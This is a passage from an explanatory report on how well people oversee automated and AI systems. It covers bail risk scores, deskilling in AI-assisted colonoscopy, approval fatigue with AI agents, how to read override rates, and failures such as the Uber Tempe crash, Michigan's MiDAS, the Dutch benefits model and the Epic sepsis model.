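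A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when deciding bail. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) used records of more than a million criminal cases to study what followed. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. The changes faded as judges returned to their old habits, so an evaluation of only the first few months would have overstated the law's lasting effect. Missed court dates and offences before trial also increased.

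According to Fogliato and colleagues, Alex Albright's 2019 study of Kentucky found that the racial gap in incarceration widened for two reasons. Judges overrode recommendations for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black, and judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more than judges elsewhere did.

The second reason can apply even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. If judges in a mostly white county start releasing more people while judges in a mostly Black county change nothing, the statewide gap widens, but an audit of each judge would find no bias. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after accounting for regional trends, so the two studies disagree about how much unequal treatment by individual judges contributed.

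Overrides narrowed a racial gap at Pittsburgh's hotline and, according to Albright, widened one in Kentucky's courts. Hotline staff consulted a supervisor, and often colleagues, when making decisions. This may have helped, but the two settings differ in too many ways to be sure.

### Losing skill through disuse

To override a system well, a person has to be able to judge the case without it. Bainbridge's argument that unused skills fade now has some support from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced AI at the end of 2021 for colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The software marks possible growths on the screen. They measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

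The study covered only colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of them before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

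This is the most direct evidence so far that relying on AI can weaken the skill an overseer needs, but it isn't a randomised comparison of doctors with and without exposure to AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been busier or had different patients. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, also lower than the rate before the centres introduced it. If the software helps at all, that suggests either a large loss of skill or some other change that made adenomas harder to find or less common.

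Three months seems a short time for an expert to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have lost a habit, such as searching the whole image carefully, because they expected the software to prompt them. A habit might return within a week of turning the software off, while a lost skill would need retraining. The study doesn't show which they lost. It also didn't test whether doctors became worse at catching the AI's mistakes, though a doctor who finds fewer adenomas unaided will probably notice fewer of those the AI misses.

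The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) recommends that employers require people who work with AI to practise regularly without it, much as pilots practise without autopilot. A hospital could schedule some colonoscopies without AI and track the detection rate in them. This would give doctors practice and measure their performance, but those patients would get no help from the software. Override records can't replace this test, because doctors will override the software less often if they stop noticing what it misses, but also if the software improves.

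### AI agents that ask for permission

An *AI agent* carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running programs, with little instruction in between. Many agents ask the user for approval before doing something consequential, which makes the user a gate in Baum and Laux's sense. But one task can produce dozens of requests, many of them for harmless actions.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 93% of its requests to take an action, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026). The company published the figure when it introduced a mode in which an automated check approves most actions instead of the user. It gave the high approval rate as a reason for the change, since people who approve nearly everything may stop reading what they approve.

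*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls this "approval fatigue". It is a position paper and reports no approval rates of its own, but it explains why reviewing an agent's requests is hard. The user wants the task finished and is also supposed to check it. To judge a request, they have to remember the plan, follow what the agent has done and foresee what the next step will lead to. The agent produces this information faster than anyone can read it. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.

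Another Anthropic publication, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), describes how supervision changes with experience. New users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. One might expect experienced users to intervene less as well, but they interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work that the agent does between messages from the user.)

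The two trends fit together if experienced users stop approving each step and instead let the agent work, interrupting it when something looks wrong. This could be better supervision, because an experienced user may know which moments need attention. But these users may also interrupt more simply because they no longer approve each step, which would have let them refuse a bad one before it started.

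The figures also compare different people. Those who reach 750 sessions are probably keener on the product and better at using it than those who give up after ten, so individual users may change less than the averages suggest. Users may also interrupt because they have changed their minds or want to add a detail, rather than because they have caught an error. Neither publication reports how many harmful actions users approved, so the share they caught can't be calculated.

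Mitchell and colleagues propose that agents ask the user only about actions that need human judgment, and group related actions so that the user can review them together. They also suggest recording the user's view before the agent gives its recommendation. For people who review agents at work, they propose planting errors and giving anyone who misses them a break, a different task or retraining. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to rate staff.

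Fewer requests should tire users less, but the benefit depends on whether the developer can predict which actions are dangerous. Sending people only the cases in which a system is least confident has a similar limitation.

### Reading an override rate

The 7% of requests that Claude Code users don't approve are as hard to interpret as any other override count. With the symbols used earlier for the system's error rate (p), the hit rate (h) and the false-alarm rate (f), the override rate is

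ph + (1 − p)f

One number can't reveal three unknowns. Suppose three offices each review 1,000 outputs and override 30, and that every override of a wrong output corrects it:

| | Errors by the system | Errors caught | Right outputs rejected | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 20 | 18 | 12 | 14 |
| Office B | 200 | 28 | 2 | 174 |
| Office C | 100 | 3 | 27 | 124 |

All three offices have an override rate of 3%. Office A has a good system and attentive reviewers. In Office B, nearly every override is right, but the reviewers miss most of the errors. Office C's reviewers choose their overrides no better than chance, and they introduce more errors than they correct. A regulator who saw only the 3% could not distinguish between the offices. A higher rate would not be reassuring either, as the judges studied by Angelova and colleagues show.

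People can agree with a system's output without deferring to it. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of meetings about 207 reports of maltreatment in Douglas County, Colorado, where some teams could see a risk score. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and largely ignored those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own assessment, they tended to explain it away, for example by saying the algorithm gave too much weight to the past. The researchers found only two cases in which workers changed their decision because of a high score. Teams agreed with the score mostly because they had reached the same view themselves.

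Even the override rate can be hard to establish. De-Arteaga and colleagues' figures imply that Allegheny staff overrode 34% of mandatory flags, while Cheng and colleagues put the rate at 21%. The first figure counts the flags that staff saw during the fault. The second uses corrected scores, a longer period and a dataset that the county later replaced. An organisation that reports an override rate should specify which outputs it counted and whether reviewers saw them.

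Changes in the override rate are somewhat more useful if the system's performance is also tested separately. Mitchell and colleagues treat a falling rate of disagreement as a possible sign that reviewers are deferring to the agent, especially if the agent's work is getting more complex. They would also watch for reviews that get shorter while approvals stay constant. But signal detection theory predicts fewer overrides after a real improvement in the system, and reviewers may get faster with experience. A falling override rate is suspicious mainly when those separate tests show that the system has not improved.

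The Allegheny fault suggests that it is better to ask whether overrides become more common when the system is wrong. An organisation can check this without waiting for a fault by taking a random sample of the outputs that reviewers accepted and giving the cases to someone who has seen neither the system's output nor the reviewer's decision. A sample of 100 would contain about 18 errors at Office B, about 10 at Office C and usually none at Office A. The organisation can run a similar test by planting errors and checking whether reviewers catch them.

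Having a second expert review overrides works well for scans, job applications and computer code, where the expert can often establish the right answer. It works poorly for bail, because a second judge doesn't know what a detained defendant would have done if released either. A court has to compare judges who see similar defendants, and it may need years of cases to tell whether a particular judge's overrides improve outcomes.

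## Investigations of failed oversight and interviews with overseers

Override records seldom show why a reviewer let an error through. An investigation of a single failure often does, because investigators read the logs, watch the camera footage and question the people involved, but it can't show how often such failures happen. Nobody investigates the trips where a safety driver braked in time or the claims a clerk corrected, so a collection of case reports will make human oversight look worse than it is.

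Case reports are more useful for finding out which part of an oversight arrangement failed. In each case below, the overseer may have lacked information, time, authority or motive. This list is a rougher version of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

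The operator had to watch the road and the system, with her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency. She also had to record unusual events on a tablet. In Baum and Laux's terms, she was a switch, because the car kept going unless she intervened.

The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it never correctly predicted her path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the car to then wait one second before braking hard, in case the alarm was false and to give the operator time to take over. After that second, a crash was unavoidable, and the software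 was not designed to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. It sounded an alert about 0.2 seconds before the car struck her.

Footage from a camera facing the operator shows that, for 34% of the time the car was moving, she was looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before impact and up again about one second before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

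The operator had the authority to brake, and she would have had the information and the time if she had been watching. Of the four, motive comes closest to what was missing, though Sterz and colleagues' term "self-control" describes it better. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the NTSB cites research showing that people get worse at noticing failures when a system rarely fails.

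Uber, her employer, had done little to counter this. It banned phones in its test cars, but supervisors rarely watched the footage of operators. They still found 18 operators breaking the rule between April 2017 and February 2018, of whom Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed her footage before the crash. Uber had given her a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

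Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people, one watching the road from the driver's seat and the other noting events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, saying the new tablet had made note-taking simpler. This allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB concluded that the change removed a second observer and a reminder of the driver's duties. It also meant that the operator sometimes had to look away from the road to do her job.

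Whenever its own system was driving, Uber also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it made changes that don't depend on one person staying alert through a dull shift. It put two people in each car again and left Volvo's braking on. It also installed a camera system that immediately alerts the operator in the car, and sends a report to a supervisor, if the driver looks away for several seconds.

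### Fraud findings in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraud and set penalties. MiDAS applied fixed rules and did not learn from data, so it may not count as AI. The EDPS includes such rule-based systems in its guidance on oversight because they raise the same problem for the person checking them.

Until August 2015, MiDAS decided many cases by itself and referred others to an investigator. The agency later reviewed the fraud findings that claimants had not appealed, and published the results in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

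| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier review, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), that covered only some of the cases.

Investigators did not necessarily halve the error rate. The agency did not choose at random which cases to refer, so those cases may have been stronger to begin with. The review also covered only people who received a fraud penalty, so it left out anyone an investigator had cleared.

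Because of these gaps, the table doesn't establish how many errors investigators caught. Suppose 85% of the referred findings were wrong too, and investigators never cleared a guilty claimant. Out of 1,000 referred findings, 850 would be wrong and 150 right. For 44% of the findings left after investigation to be wrong, about 118 wrong ones must have remained, so investigators would have caught 86% of the errors. But if only 44% of the referred findings were wrong, investigators could have caught none and the table would look the same.

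The figures do show that investigators failed to stop nearly 10,000 fraud findings that the agency later withdrew. These claimants were not necessarily all entitled to the money. In most reversals across the whole review, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not meant to commit fraud.

Averaging a claimant's wages over a whole quarter accounted for 72% of the reversals in cases with staff involvement, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim account, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). For example, someone might earn $6,000 in January, lose the job, and claim benefits in February and March. Spread over the quarter's 13 weeks, the wages come to about $460 a week, so the claimant appears to have been working while claiming.

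Investigators lacked information here, since they could find the error only from a weekly breakdown of wages, which employers were often slow to supply. In another 15% of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. Investigators probably lacked authority too, because averaging was the agency's own practice until the US Department of Labor disallowed it. An investigator who carefully applied the rules could therefore confirm a false accusation.

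Investigators may also have been short of time. Government Technology quotes a September 2014 report in which older cases made up 33% of the agency's workload and the backlog was expected to continue. That figure doesn't measure how long an investigator spent on each file.

The agency said that from August 2015 people made all fraud findings. Some of those involved in the process doubted this, including John Philo of the Sugar Law Center, who told Michigan Public in May 2016 that the state was still deciding fraud cases automatically. A claimant who receives a letter cannot tell whether a person made the finding.

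### The Dutch risk model

From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch benefits office used a model to choose which applications for childcare and rent benefit its staff should check by hand. Each month the model scored every application from 0 to 1 for its risk of containing errors. Staff received the riskiest applications and decided themselves whether to change anyone's benefit.

One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) found this unlawful and discriminatory in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (July 2020).

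The model was only one part of a wider scandal, in which the authorities wrongly treated parents as fraudsters and made some of them repay thousands of euros. The model selected more than 80,000 people, about 5,500 of whom are officially recognised victims of the scandal.

The reviewers did not know why they had been given a case or what its risk score was, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the finance ministry to parliament. They simply tested the application against the legal requirements. A month earlier, Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) had criticised this lack of information as part of an opaque "black box" system.

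The criticism is only half right, because hiding the score prevents it from swaying reviewers. But an application selected for checking is already under suspicion, and without the reasons, reviewers couldn't question the selection. They also had little chance of noticing that the model kept selecting the same kinds of people. People without Dutch nationality, single parents and families with incomes under €20,000 were over-represented among the 1,000 highest childcare scores. The ministry admitted that staff had evaluated how the model worked technically and what it yielded, but had not thought enough about its output as a whole.

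Reviewers reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of the nearly 93,000 selected applications. This rate does not show that the model was good at finding errors, because a cut did not always mean that the applicant had made one. According to the ministry's letter, staff also wrongly cut benefits when documents never arrived or the office failed to record them properly. The office also applied the law strictly, so a small mistake could cost a family a great deal of money.

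An official study of these reviews, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), compared 1,200 files selected by the model with 1,200 selected in other ways. It found no sign that reviewers treated the model's cases more harshly. The evidence is much stronger for childcare than for rent, where the comparison group turned out to be unsuitable.

Even when the office treated the two groups alike, it did not necessarily treat them well. Before stopping a benefit, it was supposed to send a reminder to anyone who hadn't fully answered its questions. In the childcare files, it sent one to 71 of 221 such people selected by the model and only 14 of 197 in the comparison group. Of the 67 people in the model's childcare sample who objected or asked for a revision, 46 succeeded.

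The model was also trained on the reviewers' decisions as examples of correct and incorrect applications, so the reviewers' errors could pass into the system they were meant to correct. If a reviewer cut a benefit because the office had lost a document, the model could learn to associate similar applicants with errors and select more of them. The office also added some randomly chosen applications, which should have weakened this effect.

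Lack of time seems to have been less of a problem than in Michigan, because the office selected only as many cases as its staff could handle. The reviewers did not have information about the overall pattern of selection, and they had no authority over the model or the strictness of the law.

In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS points out that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

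### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, uses the term for people who are blamed when an automated system fails, although they had only limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the human's expense. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots, suddenly in control, mishandled the plane.

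The aftermath of the Tempe crash partly fits this description. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. They charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation, according to BusinessLive's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, raises the question of whether anyone in her position could reasonably have been expected to respond instantly.

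That question is less favourable to Vasquez than it sounds, because by the NTSB's timings an attentive driver would have had a few seconds to react. She could have prevented the crash, so she was not merely a scapegoat. But managers at Uber could also have prevented it months earlier, without quick reactions, by keeping the second operator or watching the footage. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed the company's poor supervision among the contributing factors. The NTSB does not assign legal blame, though the first line of its findings could easily be read that way.

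The crumple zone idea fits the benefits cases less well, because the main burden in Michigan and the Netherlands fell on claimants, who had even less control than the reviewers. Claimants faced penalties or repayments and then had to prove the mistake.

### Humanwashing

A newer term, "humanwashing", concerns reassurance before a failure rather than blame afterward, which was the subject of Elish's term. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which a company advertises its environmental virtues but omits the damage it does. Humanwashing means presenting a system in the best possible light by mentioning that a person is involved, without disclosing what that person can do or whether their involvement helps.

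Wilson, Swana and colleagues argue that the phrase "in the loop" lets readers imagine that a person has control when that person may only be informed. In robotics, a control loop is a real circuit that carries information in from sensors and instructions back out to motors, so a person in the loop can change what the machine does. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague "in the loop" only means keeping them informed. A system that decides on loans or benefits usually has no control loop, because its decisions don't routinely flow back to where the data came from.

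They suggest asking whether the person is helping to train the system or checking its decisions, what effect the person is supposed to have, and whether anyone has evidence of that effect. They consider it probable humanwashing if a person takes part in decisions but has no evident effect.

Michigan's figures can't establish whether its investigators caught most of the errors or none. Nobody has measured many honest oversight arrangements either, so a lack of evidence justifies doubt about the safeguard more than an accusation of deceit.

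In the Dutch case, the 2024 study repeats that staff, not the model, always made the decisions about people's entitlement. That is accurate but too reassuring, because it doesn't address who came under suspicion in the first place. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) calls a human in the loop an insufficient safeguard against this kind of discrimination, and recommends that states prohibit risk profiling in law enforcement, migration and social security.

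### Someone to answer for the decision

A reviewer who catches few errors may still be worth having. A named official can explain a decision, hear facts missing from the file and correct an obvious mistake. If the official refuses to correct it, the person affected knows whose decision to challenge, and a court has someone to question. The GDPR gives people the right to human intervention and to contest the outcome even where it allows a fully automated decision because of a contract or consent.

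Some evidence supports the value of this. In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges reversed or changed 41% of the Michigan agency's decisions, often after hearing facts the agency hadn't had. Most objections in the Dutch childcare sample also succeeded.

But appeals help only the people who file them. Appeals settled about 7% of Michigan's roughly 67,700 fraud findings from the MiDAS period. When the agency reviewed the rest, it reversed about 70% of them. In the Netherlands, people filed about 3,700 formal objections over the selected applications, or roughly six for every hundred benefits that staff cut. A right of appeal is a poor substitute for an effective check before the decision letter goes out.

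The named person also needs enough information to explain the decision. A Dutch reviewer could have told a parent which document was missing, but not why the office had picked out that parent's application. Someone also has to answer for the system as well as for the individual case. At Uber that duty fell to the head of operations, who was also the safety manager but had no experience in safety management. The EDPS warns that an organisation should not use a human in the process to deflect accountability for the system's decisions. An organisation does this if it names only the reviewer and keeps the manager who sets the workload anonymous.

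### Accounts from people who check AI at work

Investigations usually begin after something has gone wrong. Studies of routine work can show whether the same problems exist where nobody has reported a failure.

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) is a field study of radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital. The radiologists used AI tools to help diagnose breast and lung cancer and to estimate children's bone age. The tools' results often differed from the radiologists' first judgment and came without an explanation, which left the radiologists less certain.

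Radiologists in only one department consistently used the AI's results in their final judgments. They had developed ways of questioning its findings and relating them to their own knowledge. Radiologists in the other two departments ended up leaving the results out of their decisions. A hospital could truthfully report that a doctor had reviewed the output in all three departments, though the tool contributed little in two of them.

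*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study based on self-reports. It surveyed 319 office workers and other professionals who regularly used generative AI, and collected 936 examples of tasks they had done with it. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. Participants' reasons for not checking the AI's answers included a lack of time, a belief that checking wasn't part of their job, and difficulty judging or improving the answers.

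Most of these were everyday tasks, not decisions about someone's benefits or health, and the survey can't show that confidence in the AI caused people to check less. But the reasons it found are much like those in the investigations. Michigan's investigators lacked the information to judge a finding, and the Tempe operator stopped watching a car that nearly always drove itself safely. The radiologists' difficulty with unexplained results resembles that of the Dutch reviewers, although the radiologists at least knew what the tool had concluded. The Joint Research Centre's interviews also bear on motive, as some professionals put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

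The accounts can also be wrong, even about recent events. The Tempe operator told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed that she had not touched it for the previous 19 minutes.

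## Oversight while a system is designed and trained

Michigan's fraud investigators could not change the rule that averaged a claimant's wages, and the Dutch reviewers had no say over the model that selected their cases. Other people had chosen the rule and the model before any case reached a reviewer. Article 14 of the AI Act requires oversight while a system is in use, but the European expert group of 2019 also counted human involvement in the design cycle as oversight "on the loop".

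### Five decisions before release

| Decision | Who usually makes it | Error it can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| What the system should predict | The provider's product managers and data scientists | Accurate predictions of the wrong thing |
| Which cases to collect, and who labels them | The provider, with hired labellers or specialists | Groups missing from the data, mistaken labels |
| How high a score triggers action | The provider suggests a threshold, and the deployer often sets its own | Too many misses or false alarms for that workplace |
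| How to test the system, including on subgroups | The provider's testers, sometimes outside researchers | A good average that hides poor results for one group |
| Whether to release it, and whether to adopt it | Senior managers at the provider, then at the deployer | Use of a system that doesn't work well enough |

The maker of the head-scan tool could train it to predict whether a radiologist reported a bleed, or whether the patient turned out to have one. Radiologists' reports are easier to collect, but a tool trained on them would learn to miss the bleeds that radiologists miss.

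The people doing the work don't always control these decisions. *Designing a responsible AI assisted hiring pipeline* (Maddii, 2025) reports that the researcher Anna Gatzioura said at a panel that developers sometimes get the blame for bias although people much higher up set the deadlines and priorities. A tester who finds a disparity a week before launch may have no power to delay the launch. Deployers also have some influence. A guide on human oversight from Spain's AI agency, AESIA (2025), is written partly for providers' managers and assumes they will design a system to the deployer's requirements.

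### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many US health systems offer patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The help is expensive, so they use software to find the patients who need it most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if their risk score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

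The algorithm did not use race. It used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict their total medical costs for the next, and the manufacturer treated cost as a measure of need. Sicker people generally receive more care, but care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and doctors' own biases. An accurate forecast of cost therefore understated how ill Black patients were. At the score for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

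To measure the gap, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target, and none reached that figure. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The last model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, and its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of total costs, compared with 16.5% for the model trained on total cost.

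The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with equal scores. The manufacturer and the researchers replaced the cost target with an index that combined health and cost, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They tested the change on existing data, and the paper describes releasing an improved version only as a goal.

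A doctor reviewing cases one at a time would probably not have noticed the fault. A Black patient with five chronic conditions might score just below the cut-off, but so do some white patients with five conditions, and the score predicts this patient's costs well. As with the bank's loan files, the pattern is visible only in the aggregate figures. Nothing prompted doctors to consider patients below the 55th percentile, either.

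Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but the difference between 18.3% and 19.2% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.83).

Even a subgroup test could have missed the bias, because the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. To find the bias, a tester had to compare how ill the two groups were, which meant first doubting that cost was the right target. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that data scientists may not have realised how far unequal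 access to care would distort a cost-based target, and that compliance staff may not have known enough about fairness measures to audit it.

A later method needs less data to make that comparison. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that the method could identify the less biased target from 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data. Somebody still has to propose the alternative targets, which takes knowledge of both medicine and statistics.

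### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health-record software, released a model to predict it. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model before anyone had evaluated it independently, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. When outside researchers tested the model in 2021 on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false.

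Its AUROC was 0.63, meaning that if you compared a patient with sepsis to one without, the model would give the patient with sepsis the higher score 63% of the time. Chance would give 50%. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies and found an AUROC of 0.65.

Doctors probably noticed many of the false alarms, but missed patients were much harder to notice because they produce no alert and nobody on a ward counts them.

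Wong, Currey and colleagues trace the poor results of Epic's sepsis prediction model partly to design decisions (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The model used antibiotic orders as an input, but a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert that follows the order adds little. Epic had also tested the model against a non-clinical definition of sepsis.

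Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had tuned it:

| Health system | AUROC | Threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
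| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one at all four hospitals. The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so it had worked tolerably at some of them. But no single threshold would suit all four. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

Staff still have to dismiss many alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found an AUROC of 0.86 for the second version when it counted each hospital stay once, but 0.62 when it counted every prediction, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. A hospital that reads only the first figure will badly underestimate how many false alerts its staff will have to handle.

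### Choosing which cases people label

People also shape a system by labelling the examples it learns from. Specialists' time is scarce, so developers may use *active learning*, in which the model helps to choose the examples:

1. Specialists label a small first batch, and developers train the model on it.
2. The model processes the unlabelled cases, and the software selects those it is least sure of.
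3. Specialists label the selected cases.
4. Developers retrain the model on the larger set and go back to step 2.

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, tried this at a hospital in Seoul with photographs of retinas damaged by diabetes. They started with 81 labelled images and added 50 in each of eight rounds, about as many as two ophthalmologists had time to label. In the first round, choosing images at random worked best, because a barely trained model's confidence is unreliable. Later, batches made up of 70% images the model was unsure about and 30% random ones gave the best results, though their lead over purely random choice could be due to chance (p = 0.28).

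During training, if people see only the images a model is uncertain about, they may never see the ones it is confidently wrong about. The same problem can arise when a system in use sends people only its uncertain cases. Including some randomly chosen images gives people a chance of seeing these confident errors.

The same problem can arise within an image. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) describes an interface that drew labellers' attention to the boxes the model was least certain about. Labellers who saw these cues edited the more certain boxes less often than labellers who did not.

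### Expert labellers who disagree

Active learning treats the specialists' labels as correct. For *Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging* (Lepetit-Aimon, Playout and colleagues, 2026), three senior retina specialists marked four kinds of lesion on 51 photographs. On average, 38% of the lesions one specialist marked had no match in either colleague's marks. When two specialists marked the same red spot, they agreed only 51% of the time on whether it was a haemorrhage or a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. Some of the spots labelled as microaneurysms were dust on the camera lens. Two of the specialists went over disputed spots together and still couldn't agree.

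A model trained on one specialist's marks could reproduce that specialist's habits. Screening guidelines base the grade of the disease partly on the number of haemorrhages. When the researchers applied a simplified version of the guidelines to each specialist's marks, one specialist's marks led to too severe a grade for 63% of the images, and another's led to too mild a grade for 18%. Yet the specialists agreed closely when they graded the photographs directly. A developer will get more consistent labels by asking for an overall grade than by asking specialists to mark every spot, but a grade alone gives a doctor less to check.

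More labellers won't settle every disagreement. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), physicians labelled treatment choices as promoting a particular value, violating it, or doing neither. Pairs of physicians agreed on 59% of the labels, and most disagreements were about whether a value was at stake. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) traces experts' disagreements about the safety of mental-health AI to different clinical philosophies, and argues that averaging their ratings can't resolve them.

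### Labels that the AI suggests

Labellers agree with each other much more when they start from an AI's labels. In the second part of Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues' study, one of the senior specialists and two junior ones corrected lesion maps that a model had drawn on 16 of the photographs. The overlap between two people's marks (the area both marked, divided by the area either marked) averaged 0.71, compared with 0.16 when the senior specialists had started from unmarked photographs. About 90% of the lesions in the final maps came from the model.

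Such agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because everyone began with the same drawing. Still, at least one specialist deleted 13 of the 14 cotton-wool spots (pale, fluffy lesions) that the model had marked.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, showed that a model's suggestions to human labellers can distort a test of that model. They paid 410 online workers to label themes in conversations about topics such as vaccination. When people worked unaided, a majority of five chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen, compared with 81% to 87% when they saw GPT-4's suggestions. With suggestions, the workers were no faster but felt more confident.

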